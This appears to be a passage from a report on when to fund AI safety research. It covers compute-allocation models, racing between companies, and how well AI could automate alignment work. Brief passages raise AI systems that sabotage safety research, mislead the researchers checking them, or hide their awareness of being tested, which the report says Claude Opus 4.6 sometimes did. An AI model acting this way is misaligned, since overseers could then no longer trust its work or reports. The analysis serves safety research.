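In the first equation, compute doubles every six months, and productivity rises as the models improve. The second equation describes safety learning, half of which needs no dedicated compute. The other half has diminishing returns to compute, so quadrupling safety's share of compute from 5% to 20% makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. In the third equation, h is the danger of using a model of a given capability, and k is the danger of each step to a more capable one. Safety knowledge reduces both. With 5% of compute, a month of safety research lowers the danger by about 8%, and a year lowers it by 64%.

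At full speed, half of the compute goes to capabilities research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would reduce the chance of catastrophe, meaning that people permanently lose control of AI, from 75% to 40%. These figures are also a judgment by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that three-quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability scale, which full-speed development covers in the last three months.

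The results favour giving safety more compute early. If safety gets 14.8% of compute throughout, with the increase taken from customers, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. For the same total loss to customers, giving safety about a quarter of compute for the first year and 5% after that lowers the chance to 52%. A schedule with more stages, which starts above a third and returns to 5% by about month 15, gives the 51% mentioned earlier. Safety knowledge gained early helps against nearly all of the danger, because most of it still lies ahead. Customers also lose less when they give up compute while the models are weaker.

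The extra compute could instead come from capabilities research. This slows progress and gives safety knowledge longer to build up, so at the allocation Gan examines, the same amount of compute reduces the danger by 25% more. But customers then wait longer for better models. Which source is better depends partly on how much compute capabilities research already uses. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Based on those figures, Gan concludes that the compute should come from capabilities research.

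In the growth models discussed earlier, effort shifts towards safety later, as people get richer. Gan instead finds that safety spending should come early, partly because, in Gan's analysis, a given loss of service counts equally at every date and the danger ends with the 18 months. Late safety work would be worth more if some danger continued afterwards, but Gan finds that spending should still come early.

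Automation could change this answer, because the main version of the model assumes that better AI doesn't make safety research more productive. Gan shows that safety spending should rise over time, relative to customers' compute, only if safety research becomes more than 3.16 times as productive during the period.

That is a minimum, and the actual requirement can be much higher. Under Gan's formula, halfway up the capability scale at full speed, the productivity of safety research must be growing by 26.5% a month. A tenfold improvement spread evenly over the scale would provide only 21.5%. But AI researchers run on compute, so safety research might also speed up as the supply of compute grows. If the compute-dependent part of safety research grows with the square root of total compute, the requirement at the same point drops to 20.7%, and the tenfold improvement is just enough. The advice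 to spend early is therefore least reliable if AI does the safety research.

The case for spending early is also weaker if safety knowledge depreciates. In one variant, safety knowledge loses half its strength by the end, so knowledge that first cuts the danger to a quarter later cuts it only to a half. This loss raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 87% at full speed, and from 58% to 77% when 14.5% of compute goes to safety throughout. Gan tests 13 variants, and safety spending might rise relative to customers' compute in only one, which combines this loss with a threefold rise in the productivity of safety research.

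### Safety gains and faster racing

Competing companies may use some of the benefit of safety research to develop AI faster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the same equations to three companies racing for a commercial prize. In the model, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on capabilities research, chosen to maximise their joint profits, would lengthen the race to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

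Each company considers only a third of the danger its speed adds, and going faster improves its chance of winning the prize. If safety research becomes more productive, less danger remains for an extra month of delay to remove, so a company has less reason to slow down.

Suppose earlier work has made safety research 25% more productive. If companies kept spending 50% of their compute on capabilities research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they respond by raising that share to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the higher levels of productivity that Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. Early safety research keeps most of its value here, though less than a calculation for a single company would imply.

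These results depend on how strongly companies compete, which Gan doesn't measure. Gan sets the strength of competition so that companies choose to put half of their compute into capabilities research.

### Leaving the work to AI

The best reason to wait is that human effort may soon be tiny compared with what AI can do. A thousand people working for ten years provide 10,000 researcher-years. A company running 100,000 equally skilled AI researchers could do as much work in about five weeks, and they could study the systems that matter. On this view, much of today's safety research will save only a few weeks, at high cost.

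But that many researchers would duplicate one another's work and have to wait for each other's results. With the diminishing returns that Donald uses for research in general, a hundred times as many researchers produce ten times as much in a year. At that rate, the AI researchers would match the human decade in a year, which is two-thirds of the 18 months in Gan's model. They would take longer if the work also has stages that can't overlap, as Ord suggests.

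Somebody also has to judge the results. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validation the biggest question that AI-generated scientific ideas raise for policymakers and funders. The problem is probably worse in AI safety than in most sciences. A chemist can test a molecule without trusting the AI that proposed it, but safety researchers may have to rely on an AI's work before they know whether the AI is trying to mislead them.

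Another danger is that AI will speed up capabilities research before safety research. If capabilities research becomes ten times as fast two years before safety research does, it will make twenty years of progress at today's pace in that time, while safety research makes two. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts this order for most areas of capabilities research. It scores five areas of each kind of research on seven factors, combining the author's judgments with ratings from AI models. Scores range from 1 to 10, and a higher score means AI could speed up the work more easily. Capabilities research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21.

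Feedback is the factor that most favours capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can usually measure whether a change made a model better or cheaper, and their areas average 7.5 on this factor. Safety areas average 3.4 because it is often unclear whether anyone has made progress. Safety scores higher on another factor, 8.1 against 4.5, because it depends more on researchers' time and less on experiments that use a lot of compute.

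These two factors have the same weight and nearly cancel out, so most of capabilities' lead comes from the smaller factors: capabilities research involves more routine engineering, companies have more reason to automate it, and a scheming AI would be more likely to sabotage safety work. The author says that leaving out the risk of sabotage doesn't change the conclusion.

The individual scores overlap a good deal, which the averages don't show. Improving the basic training of models scores only 5.37, lower than three of the safety areas, because compute limits it heavily. Theoretical work on alignment scores lowest, at 4.04. The forecast took about a week to make, and its author warns that it is sensitive to the weights.

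A commenter argues that capabilities research will become harder to automate than one would expect from the scores. Once AI can do most tasks that take a week, researchers have to run week-long tests, or find a faster substitute, to tell whether a new model is better. Many safety researchers could still work with tasks that take minutes or hours. The author offers to defer to the commenter on this. This difference may narrow the gap, but it doesn't solve the problem of judging whether safety research has succeeded.

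AI can already do some safety research when people supply good tools and a way to grade the answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The second copy can succeed only if the description contains the right information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped reveal that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

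Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave the tool to AI agents, which had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This is good evidence that earlier safety research can make AI researchers more productive, but weaker evidence that AI can take over the whole job. The people who set the test already knew what was wrong with the model, whereas nobody would know this in advance about a new model that may have learned to hide something.

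Early safety research is more likely to keep its value if AI researchers can use it than if they can simply repeat it. Suppose ten people spend a year building a test that makes automated safety research 5% more productive. The test is worth 50 researcher-years if AI then does the equivalent of 1,000 researcher-years of work, and 5,000 if AI does 100,000. By contrast, a detailed study of a current model loses value as AI labour gets cheaper, unless someone needs the result before AI can produce it.

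The forecast mostly recommends work of this kind, such as making progress in safety easier to measure, writing detailed research proposals for AI to carry out, and building the software for automated research now so that researchers can plug in better models later. A company could also use each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. Some of the tools would probably speed up capabilities research too, but the forecast still recommends building them because they should help safety research considerably more.
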